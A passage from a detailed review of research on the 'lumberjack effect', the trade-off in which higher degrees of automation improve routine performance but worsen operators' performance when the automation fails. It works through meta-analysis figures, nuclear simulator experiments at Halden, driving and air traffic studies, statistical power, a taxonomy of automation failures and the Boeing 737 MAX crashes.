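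They had a plausible explanation in the generation effect, which is that people remember things better when they produce them themselves. An operator who chooses each action has to think about the state of the system, and can use that knowledge when the automation breaks down. An operator who only receives recommendations may never gain it. If this is right, the uncrewed aircraft's software could safely estimate the storm risk for every route, but letting it recommend a route would be risky.

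The evidence for the boundary is very thin. Only two of the six experiments have a value for failure performance in the paper's table, −.82 for the experiment by Manzey and colleagues and −1 for the other. Their average is −.91, so the published −.90 must rest on these two alone. The six routine values in the table average about +.74, not +.68, but this discrepancy does not weaken the argument. Both experiments used the same life-support simulator in the same Berlin laboratory, and two members of Onnasch's group co-authored each study.

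Neither experiment isolates the step from analysis to selection. In the first, students whose aid listed what to do recovered about as well as students whose aid only diagnosed the fault. Students at the next level, whose aid also carried out the actions, recovered less well, plausibly because they had gone two hours without stabilizing the system themselves.

The other experiment compared only two aids, one that diagnosed the fault and one that also carried out the repair, so any drop in performance with the second could have come from automating the choice, the action or both. Its 32 students worked one session in the daytime and another at night after more than 20 hours awake. Students with the more automated aid had noticeably more trouble returning to manual control at night than during the day, while those with the simpler aid did not. The meta-analysis scored this result −1, the worst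 possible score, though the result may apply more to exhausted operators than to operators in general.

These two experiments also account for much of the overall result on failure, so much of the evidence for the lumberjack effect came from one simulator. The other seven average −.17, which would not differ significantly from zero on the same test. This does not refute the effect, because removing two of the three most negative results would weaken any average.

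Experiments with aids that were sometimes wrong give better support for the boundary. Manzey and colleagues describe two, one on command-and-control decisions and one with pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. In both, wrong information did more damage when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the situation. The meta-analysis did not count these results as failure performance, because the automation had not broken down. The pattern did not hold for the students in Berlin, who followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with all three aids.

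Different kinds of automation may create different risks. Recommendations could make people more likely to accept a bad decision, while automating the action could leave them less able to take over. If so, a single boundary would not describe the risks accurately. Onnasch's group advised keeping people involved in both choosing and carrying out actions wherever a takeover matters, but their experiments support the advice about carrying out actions better than the advice about choosing them.

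They also rejected the older recommendation of medium levels, arguing that every step up seems to bring more risk and that no degree of automation is free of drawbacks. Their data do not establish this either. An average of rank correlations can show that performance when the automation fails generally declines as the level rises, but not that it declines at every step, and they conceded that they could not tell whether the trade-off was linear.

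### Experiments since 2014

Later studies have been larger, and their results have been mixed. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task in which they had to keep aircraft from passing too close to each other. For half of the students, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student judged whether each pair would conflict. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. Both versions handled 24 conflicts correctly and missed six.

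Students with the highlighting software resolved the missed conflicts faster, as the lumberjack effect predicts. With 102 people in each group, this is firmer evidence than most experiments before 2014 provided. Whichever software they had, students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue was higher than usual. They resolved more when they trusted the automation more than usual, although in the same researchers' previous study rising trust had slowed people down. A prediction based only on the degree of automation therefore leaves out the effects of workload, fatigue and trust.

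Another 2025 experiment from the University of Western Australia, with 192 participants, had quite different results. It also used software that highlighted possible conflicts and software that resolved them, but some people had both at once, and the automation failed only once. When the automatic resolution failed but the highlighting still worked, people who had both noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had automatic resolution alone, and eight percentage points fewer of them missed it.

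When the highlighting failed, however, people did much worse. The share who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher among those who had only the highlighting than among those who had only automatic resolution. When both kinds failed together, it was 15 points higher. This is the reverse of the lumberjack prediction, since more people missed the failure of the less automated system. The researchers suggested that people had come to rely on the highlighting to know where to look, so they overlooked a conflict that it did not mark.

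The two Australian experiments may be compatible. Six failures in an hour and a half give people good reason to keep checking, while a single failure after a run of correct highlights surprises them. The first result also concerns response speed, which researchers can measure only when someone responds, while the second includes people who never noticed the problem. The degree of automation was not enough to predict who would cope, because the result also depended on what the operator used the automation for and which part of it failed.

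The part of the prediction about routine performance has held up better. In *Beyond Task Performance* (2025), an experiment on people working with a robot, errors fell with every increase in the robot's support. But people's sense of control and absorption in the task were highest at the two middle settings and lower at both ends, a pattern that a rank correlation tends to miss.

Driving provides the largest body of later data. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. All compared manual driving with supervising a car that steers and controls its own speed. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when the automation was on, but their mental workload did not differ significantly.

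This fits only part of the lumberjack account. Drivers' attention did wander, which is how operators are supposed to end up out of the loop, but their workload did not drop as expected. The individual studies had found that workload fell, stayed level or, in one case, rose because drivers had to supervise the system for a long time. Measures of workload also often disagree, and Vasta and Biondi combined questionnaires with reaction times and bodily signals such as heart rate and pupil size.

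Their method avoids several problems of the 2014 analysis. They converted each result into a standardized effect size and calculated its uncertainty, so that a small difference did not count the same as a large one. When a paper did not report the necessary numbers, they read them off its graphs or calculated them from its test statistics. But they compared only manual and partly automated driving, and left out studies that looked only at drivers taking back control, so their analysis cannot show whether drivers handle automation failures worse as cars become more automated.

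Nearly all of this research concerns people who had been taught a specific task. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argue that this evidence doesn't cover generative AI, which can automate all four stages at once, from gathering information to specifying an action. By their count, nearly a billion people use it, for almost anything and usually without training. They leave open whether the lumberjack effect would be stronger, weaker or different in kind for these users, because nobody has done the necessary experiments.

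It is not obvious how to design those experiments. The students in Berlin learned to run the life-support system in a four-and-a-half-hour session and had to pass a test before they worked with an aid, so they had a manual skill to lose. Someone who has never drafted a contract has no such skill to fall back on when a chatbot's draft contains a mistake. A researcher would need another measure of failure performance, such as whether the person notices the mistake or knows to ask someone who would.

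## Do the predictions hold for trained operators doing realistic work?

The lumberjack effect could be weaker or stronger among professionals than among students, and experiments on students cannot show which. Nuclear operators, airline pilots and air traffic controllers have years of experience and usually work in teams, so they might be able to follow an automated process that a student could not. But they also have more skill to lose, and their equipment can fail in more ways.

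Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology see no reliable sign of the effect in realistic work. Their evidence comes from the few experiments in the meta-analysis that did not use students, and from experiments at the Halden laboratory. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues disputed this evidence in 2020, as did Mica Endsley in 2024, and Jamieson and Skraaning replied to both critiques.

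### The four experiments without students

Four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning set out their results separately, using the correlations that Onnasch's group had calculated:

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Routine performance | Failure performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues, 2009 | Six military personnel, not specialists in the task | Routing uncrewed aircraft | −.82 | No result | 0 |
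| Cummings and Mitchell, 2007 | Active-duty military personnel, three at each level | Supervising uncrewed aircraft in a futuristic scenario | 0 | No result | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005 | 20 experienced air traffic controllers | Detecting conflicts between aircraft | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder, 2001 | Airline pilots | Dealing with ice in a full flight simulator | +1 | No result | No result |

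The four correlations for routine performance average +.05, compared with +.51 for all 16 experiments that measured it, so the other 12, which used students, must average about +.66. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that levels may well predict how people perform on simple tasks they learned a few hours earlier, but that the meta-analysis should have warned readers against applying the predictions to complex work.

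The warning was reasonable, but these four experiments are poor evidence that the effect disappears among professionals. Calhoun's participants did not do their own jobs, and Cummings and Mitchell's did a job that did not exist yet. Only one of the four experiments reports how participants performed when the automation failed, which is the half of the prediction that matters most for safety.

The meta-analysis also counted every nonsignificant difference as a tie, so its zeros hide some differences. Endsley pointed out that the results were in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts. Cummings and Mitchell's participants did worse when the software acted unless they objected (p = .07), especially if they had to replan often. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid (p = .14). Calhoun's participants tended to be slower at higher levels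 when the automation was unreliable (p = .16). Combining the three p values with Fisher's method, a standard technique, gives about .04. But each experiment measured several things and Endsley selected these results, so the combined figure is only suggestive.

Metzger and Parasuraman's row is in dispute. According to Endsley, the aid significantly improved the controllers' performance in normal conditions (p = .01), so the correlation for routine performance should have been positive rather than zero. Replacing that zero with +1 would raise the average for the four experiments from +.05 to +.30. Endsley also says the study did not measure situation awareness, which would leave that cell blank. Since Onnasch's group also accepted indirect signs of awareness, the zero in that cell may come from a measure Endsley would not count. The zero for routine performance is harder to explain, unless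 the group used a different measure of performance.

Sarter and Schroeder's result supports the lumberjack effect more than the table suggests. In their experiment, wrong recommendations about ice harmed pilots' performance more than wrong descriptions did, but the meta-analysis did not count that as failure performance. The table therefore omits some of the best evidence that professionals' performance suffers more from the errors of more automated systems.

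### Three experiments at Halden

The Halden experiments came much closer to real work. In 2009 researchers gave crews a simulated nuclear plant that largely ran itself. The automation took the reactor from a cold start to half power and monitored it for basic deviations, and the operators stepped in when something failed. The operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant. If high levels of automation push people out of the loop, the effect should have appeared in these crews.

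The researchers looked for signs that crews were out of the loop in their awareness scores, task performance, video, simulator logs and interviews. A process expert also watched each crew and pressed buttons when it seemed to lose or regain track of the plant. This produced 17 probable cases, against 127 in which the crew stayed in the loop. After experts examined the 17 more closely, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred.

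This exploratory study had no comparison plant with less automation, so even if all 17 cases had been genuine, nobody could have said whether automation caused them. The experiment also varied the displays, the staffing and the complexity of the scenarios, any of which could have affected how well crews kept up.

The two other experiments, both from 2002, did compare degrees of automation. They concerned the written procedures that nuclear operators follow step by step. A computerized procedure system can display these procedures, fetch the readings each step requires and carry out some of the steps.

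The first experiment used a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF. More automated procedures made routine work more efficient, as the lumberjack effect predicts, but had no significant effect on failure performance, situation awareness or workload. Jamieson and Skraaning suggested several reasons for the missing effects. The participants worked alone instead of in crews, did not have to use the procedure system and, according to one of the researchers' slides, were mostly engineers. A summary table in the same talk, however, lists them as licensed operators.

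The experiment was also very small. The test for routine performance has 2 and 10 degrees of freedom, which implies six participants if each of them used all three versions. A sample that size can reveal a large benefit, as this one did, but not finding a cost is very weak evidence that there was none.

The second experiment tested eight licensed three-person crews on a full-scope simulator at Halden. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) presented it as a test of the lumberjack effect, although the original researchers had not planned it as one. The crews worked with four degrees of automation, ranging from carrying out the procedure by hand to having software do most of it.

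Each scenario began with a half-hour test of the plant's pressure-relief system. The crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that the corresponding relief valves had shut. One relief valve stayed open, and the crew was supposed to stop the flow through it by closing a block valve. Then a disturbance, such as a leak in the turbine hall, made the relief valves operate again. The crew now had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, and the faulty valve caused trouble a third time. The researchers randomly assigned four variants of this scenario, with different valves and disturbances, to the degrees of automation.

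| Measure | Lumberjack prediction as automation increases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Response time and task performance with the faulty valve | Worse | No significant change |
| Workload | Lower | No significant change |
| Situation awareness | Worse | Better |
| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | No direct prediction | Worse |
| Operators' ratings of their own out-of-the-loop problems | Worse, if the ratings are accurate | Worse |

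Jamieson and Skraaning put most weight on the awareness result and the lack of an effect on performance. They wrote that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems". Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Human Factors* that the experiment could not support such a strong conclusion (*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*). They conceded that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings and called the question open. Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their position in their response, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

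### Did the automation fail?

Wickens's group argued that the experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, because the relief valve failed but the procedure software did not. In a proper test, the software would have become unavailable, recommended a wrong step or failed to report a problem. If software helps people manage faults and keeps working during one, more of it might well improve their performance, which is consistent with the lumberjack effect.

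Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the stuck valve did stop the automation. The software had signaled the valves to reset and could not continue because one had not closed. Endsley sided with Wickens's group on most other points but agreed with Jamieson and Skraaning on this one, and thought the situation was representative of many automation failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning are right that operators often have to take over because the automation cannot handle a situation, so the Halden experiment bears on failure performance in the broad sense. But the meta-analysis counted only complete failures of the automation, so the experiment does not repeat its test. Jamieson and Skraaning have also classified the experiment's result inconsistently. In a 2018 table they put it under routine performance, but in their 2020 article they treat it as failure performance and say that the study had no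 measure of routine performance.

Wickens also objected that this measure was missing. The lumberjack effect is a trade-off, so an experiment that measures only one side of it cannot test the whole effect. But the results for that side are still valid. If more automation makes people worse at coping with failures, the crews should have coped worse at higher degrees of automation, whether or not anyone recorded their routine performance.

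### Did the operators know what was happening?

The awareness result is the only one in the experiment that directly contradicts the lumberjack effect, and it depends on an unusual questionnaire. After each scenario, operators rated from 1 to 6 how important each of eight process parameters, such as a pressure or a temperature, had been to how events unfolded. Plant experts had judged the same parameters in advance, and the researchers scored each answer by whether it agreed with the experts' judgment.

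Wickens's group objected that knowing which parameters matter is different from knowing their current values. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The group also thought the questionnaire partly measured general knowledge of the plant. Endsley added that operators answered only at the end, when they might already have worked out what had gone wrong, so their answers could not show how quickly they had understood it.

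Jamieson and Skraaning answered that no measure of awareness has been validated enough in process control to serve as a standard. The faulty valve also kept causing trouble throughout the scenario, so experienced operators did not have to recall an isolated event. They also explained that Halden researchers had earlier tracked operators' eye movements to see whether they looked at the important parts of the displays. Those scores correlated moderately with a conventional test that freezes the simulation, with a magnitude of about .5 in each of two studies. But scoring the eye movements by hand took too long, so the researchers designed the questionnaire to capture some of the same information.

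These correlations support the eye-movement measure, not the questionnaire that replaced it. However, the questionnaire had detected differences between scenarios in another Halden experiment, so it measures something, though perhaps not what operators need when automation fails.

The same people worked with all four degrees of automation, which weakens the objection about general knowledge. Their general knowledge was much the same each time, so it could not by itself have made their scores rise. The more automated versions may have taught the operators which parameters mattered, for example by drawing attention to them. That would be a real benefit, but an operator could gain it without following the plant any more closely from minute to minute.

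Endsley also doubted the result because the confidence intervals for the four conditions overlapped. Jamieson and Skraaning were right to reject this argument. Suppose that as automation increases, one operator agrees with the experts on two, three, four and then five parameters, and another on five, six, seven and eight. Both improve at every step, but the difference between them widens the confidence intervals around the averages. An analysis that compares each operator's own results across the conditions removes that difference.

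A better statistical reason for caution lies in the size of the effect. Jamieson and Skraaning say that automation accounted for 30% of the variation in awareness. This is the figure for a straight-line trend across the four conditions, and it leaves out variation that the analysis assigns to other sources. The test of any difference among the four conditions gives F = 2.68 with 3 and 63 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to a share of

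(3 × 2.68) / (3 × 2.68 + 63) = .11,

or 11%. The same formula gives 20% for the operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop problems and 41% for their ratings of cooperation with the automation. On equal terms, then, both sets of complaints were larger effects than the gain in awareness.

The 63 degrees of freedom also show that the analysis treated about 22 operators as separate cases, though they belonged to eight crews. People in one crew see the same events and talk to each other, so their answers are not independent. The awareness result was only just significant (p = .05) and could easily become non-significant in an analysis that accounted for crews. The cooperation result (F = 14.69) exceeded the threshold for significance by much more.

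### How much do the operators' complaints count?

Wickens's group thought the ratings deserved more weight because operators were directly rating the problems that the lumberjack effect describes. Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, made the related argument that experts manage their workload by changing how they work, for instance by postponing less urgent tasks, so their performance can hold up even as they approach their limit. If they say that more automation makes the job harder to control, they may be reporting a loss of spare capacity that has not yet caused an error.

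Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the model predicts performance, workload and awareness, not how operators perceive the automation. The operators may have disliked the automated procedures because the procedures were new, or because the operators had a negative attitude to automation or sensed what the experimenters expected.

Novelty is a serious alternative explanation, since the most automated version was also the furthest from what the crews were used to. But novelty may also have helped them, because operators who distrust new software probably watch it closely, which would protect them when it stops. After some years with a reliable system, they might complain less but also check it less. The crews had also built their manual skills in their ordinary work, and a few sessions with automated procedures could not have eroded them. Like the experiments with students, this one therefore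 could not show the slow loss of skill that worried Bainbridge.

It is also hard to justify trusting the awareness questionnaire while dismissing the ratings. Operators provided both, and the ratings, which Jamieson and Skraaning discounted, showed the stronger result. The ratings do not establish that automation harmed performance, but it is wrong to say that the experiment gave the lumberjack effect no support.

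### What could eight crews show?

Wickens's group and Endsley both suspected that eight crews were too few to reveal an effect on performance. The calculation below, which is original to this report, shows how serious the problem is in the simplest case, where each crew works with two versions of the software and the researchers use a paired t test at the 5% level.

The size of an effect is the average difference between the versions divided by the standard deviation of that difference across crews:

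*d* = average difference / standard deviation of the differences.

If the more automated version slows crews by 24 seconds on average, and the slowdown varies among crews with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, *d* is 1.2. At that effect size, nearly nine crews in ten would be slower with the more automated version.

| True effect (*d*) | Chance that eight crews give a significant result |
|---|---|
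| 0.2 | About 8% |
| 0.5 | About 23% |
| 0.8 | About 50% |
| 1.2 | Just over 80% |

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect. With eight crews, they have that chance only when the effect size is about 1.2 or more, and 0.8 is already considered large by convention. In the example above, a 16-second slowdown would be important in a control room, but the experiment would fail to detect it half the time.

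If the average difference between two versions had been exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would have run from −0.84 to +0.84. That null result would count against a very large effect, but it would still be compatible with a large harm or a large benefit from automation.

Loft recommended Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly the data favor no effect over some effect. But even with Bayesian statistics, eight crews would provide little evidence. If the average difference were exactly zero, the usual default settings would give odds of only about 3 to 1 in favor of no effect, which is around the threshold for what Loft calls weak evidence. Jamieson and Skraaning had reservations about the method because its results depend on prior beliefs that can be highly subjective.

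One of their two answers to the charge of low power was that calculating an experiment's power from its own observed results is questionable. They are right, because such a calculation only restates the p value. The figures above do not have this problem, since they depend on the number of crews and not on the results.

In their other, more substantial answer, they admitted that statistical power may have been somewhat low for response time and task performance, and added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The larger analysis had a power of .94, and automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). Endsley did not address this reanalysis, which makes the null result more credible.

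How much more depends on details missing from the power figure of .94. Power is the chance of detecting an effect of a particular size, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave no size when they restated the result in 2024. It also matters whether the extra scenarios brought in more crews. Running the same eight crews through more scenarios would measure each crew more precisely, but it could not show whether other crews respond to automation differently.

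Endsley also objected that the crews met a stuck valve in every scenario, so they were unlikely to be surprised after the first. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the researchers had randomized the order of the conditions, and that the problem had not become easy. Some crews never found the solution with the block valve, and others had to rediscover it when the disturbance changed.

Randomizing the order prevents one degree of automation from systematically coming last, but crews still learn to expect the stuck valve after they first meet it. With eight crews and four conditions, an average of only two crews met their first stuck valve with any given degree of automation. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about how crews handle a difficult fault they expect, but almost none about how they handle the first failure of a system they had relied on, which is usually the failure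 that matters in real plants because failures there are rare.

The two sides also disagreed about what a null result would mean, even in a larger study. Endsley treats the lumberjack effect as probabilistic. Higher levels of automation make problems more likely, but training, displays and competing tasks also affect the odds, so a few studies that fail to find the effect do not refute it. Endsley suggested that the software in this study may have displayed its workings well, and that following a checklist with nothing else to do may not push people out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning called the second suggestion plainly wrong, because the crews had to monitor the plant and deal with several developing problems at once. They also objected that if a model's predictions are universal, its defenders cannot dismiss contrary evidence by citing conditions that are not in the model.

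Both positions have merit. A tendency that holds only on average will be missing from many small experiments. But if it is strong enough to matter to designers, it should appear once researchers have tested enough crews. Its defenders also have to name the conditions under which it disappears before they see the results. Clear displays are not a dependable explanation for its absence. In an earlier study of nuclear control rooms by Skraaning and others, a more transparent display improved operators' awareness and trust, but it did not improve performance overall and made operators worse at detecting disturbances.

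### Other nuclear experiments

An experiment in China found almost exactly what the lumberjack effect predicts for awareness, workload and routine performance. In *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021) had people respond to a ruptured steam generator tube, an accident that can release radioactive coolant. They used procedures on paper, the same procedures on a screen with links between them, and a computerized version that also displayed the readings and systems relevant to each step.

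With the computerized version, performance was best and workload lowest, but awareness was worst. The researchers froze the simulation once in each run and asked participants questions about the plant. The share of correct answers was about 16 percentage points lower with computerized procedures than with paper. Participants noticed less of what was on the displays and were worse at predicting what would happen next, though they understood the meaning of the information equally well with all three versions. Qing and colleagues thought people with the computerized version concentrated on the procedure screen and neglected the other three screens.

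This contradicts the Halden result on awareness, but the participants in the Chinese experiment were 20 students of nuclear engineering and related subjects. None had operated a plant, and they had three hours of training followed by some practice. They worked alone, whereas real operators handle such accidents as a team and could divide the screens among themselves. The two experiments also measured awareness differently, one during the scenario and the other after it. Any of these differences could explain why the results conflict. The procedures never failed in the Chinese experiment, so it cannot show whether the lower awareness would have done harm.

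The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tested a prediction about workload in an experiment described in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues. Forty-five people recruited from a university worked through 25 steps of an emergency procedure with two kinds of automation. One kind acted only after the participant approved. The other, which counts as the higher level, acted unless the participant overrode it within a set time. Both were right about 90% of the time.

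The researchers expected the higher level to reduce workload, but it did not. Participants felt more rushed, rating the time pressure at 28 out of 100 compared with 19 at the lower level. Their workload ratings during the task were also higher overall. Steps that required them to watch an instrument for changes were the most demanding at the lower level but the least demanding at the higher one, while simple checks became harder. The checks may have become harder because participants had limited time to override the software. All the ratings were low, however, so the experiment shows little about operators under heavy load.

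Results from other nuclear simulations are also mixed. Watkins and colleagues cite research in which automation made it easier to shut down a reactor but not to reset alarms. In another experiment, automatic resetting was faster and took less effort, but experienced operators still preferred to do it by hand. *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several degrees of automation for controlling a steam generator. The best combined results came from high automation and from a level at which the machine acts with the operator's consent. This gives some support to designers who want to automate more, but a combined score for normal operation does not show how operators would manage without the automation.

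Whether students can stand in for operators may depend on the task. In its earlier experiments, the US regulator found that novices and operators reported similar workload on simple steps, such as checking a reading or operating a control. To make the comparison fair, the researchers had cut the controls on the novices' panels by 43%. A later study found that former operators also responded broadly as novices did. These results justify using students to study individual steps that follow a rule, but they do not extend to diagnosing an unfamiliar fault, where an operator's knowledge of the plant should matter most and where the lumberjack effect predicts the greatest harm. To test that, researchers would have to take the same automation away from novices and licensed crews without warning, with enough crews to detect a moderate effect (*d* = 0.5). A paired comparison needs about 34 crews for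 this, more than four times as many as Halden had.

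## What counts as an automation failure, and do accidents confirm the predictions?

The 2014 meta-analysis counted only one kind of automation failure, in which the automation is taken away without warning. The operator then needs an up-to-date picture of the situation and enough manual skill to carry on. Suppose instead that ice covers the weather radar of the uncrewed aircraft, so the radar shows clear sky. The route software keeps working and steers into the storm. The operator now has to notice that a system with no visible fault is wrong, work out how to stop it, and only then fly the aircraft. Someone who copes well with a sudden loss of automation might cope badly with this kind of failure.

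The definition of "failure" also determines which evidence bears on the lumberjack effect. If only a fault inside the automation counts, the iced radar is not an automation failure, and the operator's struggle with it is not evidence for or against the prediction. Sebok and Wickens adopted a broader definition in 2017, which counts any unexpected behavior by the automation. Under that definition, an autopilot that worked perfectly could count as failing if it surprised a novice.

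Wickens has used both a narrow and a broad definition of automation failure. His group used the narrow one to argue that the stuck valve at Halden was not a failure of the procedure software. A prediction becomes very hard to refute if its defenders apply the narrow definition to unfavorable experiments and the broad one to favorable accidents.

### A taxonomy of failure mechanisms

Skraaning and Jamieson looked for a definition between these two in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), drawing on three aviation events. They sorted failures by mechanism, a characteristic pattern in which components, software and operators perform or interact poorly. The mechanism is separate from the event's initial trigger and the crew's response.

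| Category | Typical mechanisms | Example on the uncrewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | Loss of power, broken hardware or a programming error in a single function | The route software shuts down |
| Systemic automation failure | Bad sensor data, conditions outside the design, automatic systems working against each other | The radar ices over and the software flies into the storm |
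| Human-automation interaction breakdown | Hidden modes, misleading advice, a poor division of authority | The software switches to saving fuel with no sign on the display, and the operator thinks it is avoiding the storm |
| Human or organizational slip or misconception | Accidental switching on or off, inadequate training, fatigue | Nobody told the operator that the software ignores icing |

Skraaning and Jamieson called the first three categories automation-induced and treated the fourth separately. The journal published fifteen invited commentaries, and Skraaning and Jamieson revised the taxonomy in their reply.

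Some types of failure are hard to tell apart. Shayne Loft asked how misleading advice from an unreliable aid (an interaction breakdown) differs from the output of a faulty program (an elementary failure). Skraaning and Jamieson answered that they had grouped mechanisms by their nature, not by their effect on the operator. An elementary failure is a loss of function, while an interaction breakdown is a weakness in the design of the interaction. An engineer with access to the code can apply that distinction, but an operator looking at a wrong recommendation usually can't.

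### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. Barshi, Degani and colleagues write in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that Boeing designed MCAS to make the MAX feel and pitch like the previous 737.

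*Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) reports that MCAS activated when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was high, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. While all three conditions held, MCAS commanded 8.5 seconds of nose-down movement and then repeated the command. It read the angle of attack from a single sensor.

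On Lion Air flight 610, the first of the two crashes, that sensor gave wrong readings from the start. The captain's control column began shaking to warn of a stall as the aircraft took off, and alerts soon showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The crew then retracted the flaps, which armed MCAS, a system they did not know existed. The captain countered 21 activations with a thumb switch before handing control to the first officer, who did not counter it enough to keep the aircraft from diving into the sea.

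This one accident belongs in several categories of the taxonomy:

- **Elementary:** The sensor was faulty, but MCAS lost no function and ran as programmed. On a narrow definition, the automation did not fail, and according to Sidney Dekker and David Woods many people said exactly that.
- **Systemic:** MCAS acted on bad data, and it had enough authority to put the aircraft into a dive.
- **Interaction:** On this aircraft, pulling back on the column normally stops the electric motor from driving the nose down. Boeing disabled that cutout while MCAS was active. As Barshi and colleagues point out, pilots who did not know which system was moving the stabilizer could not predict whether pulling back would help.
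- **Organizational:** Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' training.

An analyst who had to choose one of these categories could defend at least two, so any count of accidents by category will partly depend on what the analyst emphasizes.

The crashes broadly fit the lumberjack effect, since a system that normally did not interfere did enormous harm when it went wrong. But they do not fit the usual explanation for the effect, in which an operator with too little to do loses track of what is happening. MCAS worked only with the autopilot off, so the Lion Air pilots were flying by hand, with a shaking control column and several alerts to diagnose. Barshi and colleagues think stress had probably narrowed the first officer's attention.

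Better awareness might not have been enough either. The Ethiopian crew had supposedly been told about MCAS and how to disable it. But according to Dekker and Woods, the aircraft was then diving too fast for the pilots to move the stabilizer with the hand wheel, and turning the electric motor back on also reactivated MCAS.

Assigning the aircraft a level of automation would have done little to help anyone foresee this. Most of the aircraft's control was manual at the time, but one function, MCAS, was acting near the top of the 1978 scale. A low rank for the whole aircraft would have hidden MCAS, while a high rank would have suggested that the pilots were only watching.

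Boeing's redesign lets MCAS activate only if the two angle-of-attack sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees and MCAS has not already activated during the same episode. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that a person who saw the original signal indicate a stall throughout a normal takeoff and climb would have concluded that the sensor was broken. The new conditions catch this particular fault, but designers still have to anticipate other faults.

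### Which failures do experimenters use?

If failures differ this much, experiments should sample them widely. Skraaning and Jamieson suspected that researchers relied almost entirely on the sudden, unexplained loss of a function. Kanaan and Donmez checked this for driving. They reviewed 164 studies and used the taxonomy to classify 93 failure events. Skraaning and Jamieson relay the results:

| Type of failure | Studies |
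|---|---|
| Interaction breakdown, specifically unexpected or hidden modes | 82 |
| Elementary failure, in takeover scenarios | 22 |
| Systemic failure | 2 |

The counts add up to 106, so some studies must appear more than once. The published percentages are also inconsistent, because 82 studies are 88% of 93, as stated, but 22 are 24%, not the stated 20%.

These errors are too small to change the conclusion that sudden loss of a function is not the standard failure in driving research. This partly contradicts Skraaning and Jamieson. But Kanaan and Donmez found that many of the studies used similar takeover scenarios, in which the car stops driving itself and the driver has to resume. Some of those could plausibly go in either of the first two rows, which is Loft's problem again. The last row is the least ambiguous, but its two studies are far too few to show how drivers respond when a car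 acts on bad data as if it were correct.

Kanaan and Donmez suggested several reasons for the lack of variety. Researchers have to guess how new technology will fail, realistic failures are expensive to stage, and many research questions do not seem to need them. Convenience may also be a reason.

Experiments can present realistic failures at unrealistic times. Loft, who included his own work in the criticism, noted that experimenters usually give each participant a fixed number of failures in random order, so participants can learn only how often the automation fails. In the aviation and defence settings he had observed, reliability depended on the circumstances, and people learned when to expect trouble. Laboratory results could therefore exaggerate the harm from familiar weaknesses, which experienced operators can anticipate. They could also understate the harm from unfamiliar weaknesses,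 because operators who have learned when to expect trouble may be less watchful at other times.

### Endsley's 26 aviation events

Accident records avoid the problem of artificial failures, and Mica Endsley relied on them to defend the lumberjack effect. She took her list from Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019), which describes 26 accidents and incidents between 1972 and 2013. She had already cited the report in testimony to Congress about the 737 MAX.

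Endsley found that 58% of the 26 events involved operators who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. Difficulty in directing the automation was involved in 36%, and confusion about what it was doing in 27%. The figures total more than 100% because some events had several problems. (The 36% cannot be exact, since nine events would be 35% and ten would be 38%.) Bad input to the automation contributed to only two events, or 8%.

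The oldest case is a good example of a crew out of the loop. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami was preoccupied with an apparent landing gear fault. A light push on the control wheel disengaged the altitude hold, nobody heard the warning, and the aircraft crashed. At Strasbourg in 1992, the crew of an Air Inter A320 apparently selected a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. At Warsaw in 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed on a wet runway with a strong tailwind. The aircraft's logic did not register that it was on the ground, so the spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late and the aircraft overran the runway.

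The list covers airline crews doing their ordinary jobs, so it is strong evidence that loss of awareness and confusion about modes also occur outside experiments with student participants and simplified tasks. Any account of automation that left out these problems would be a poor guide for designers.

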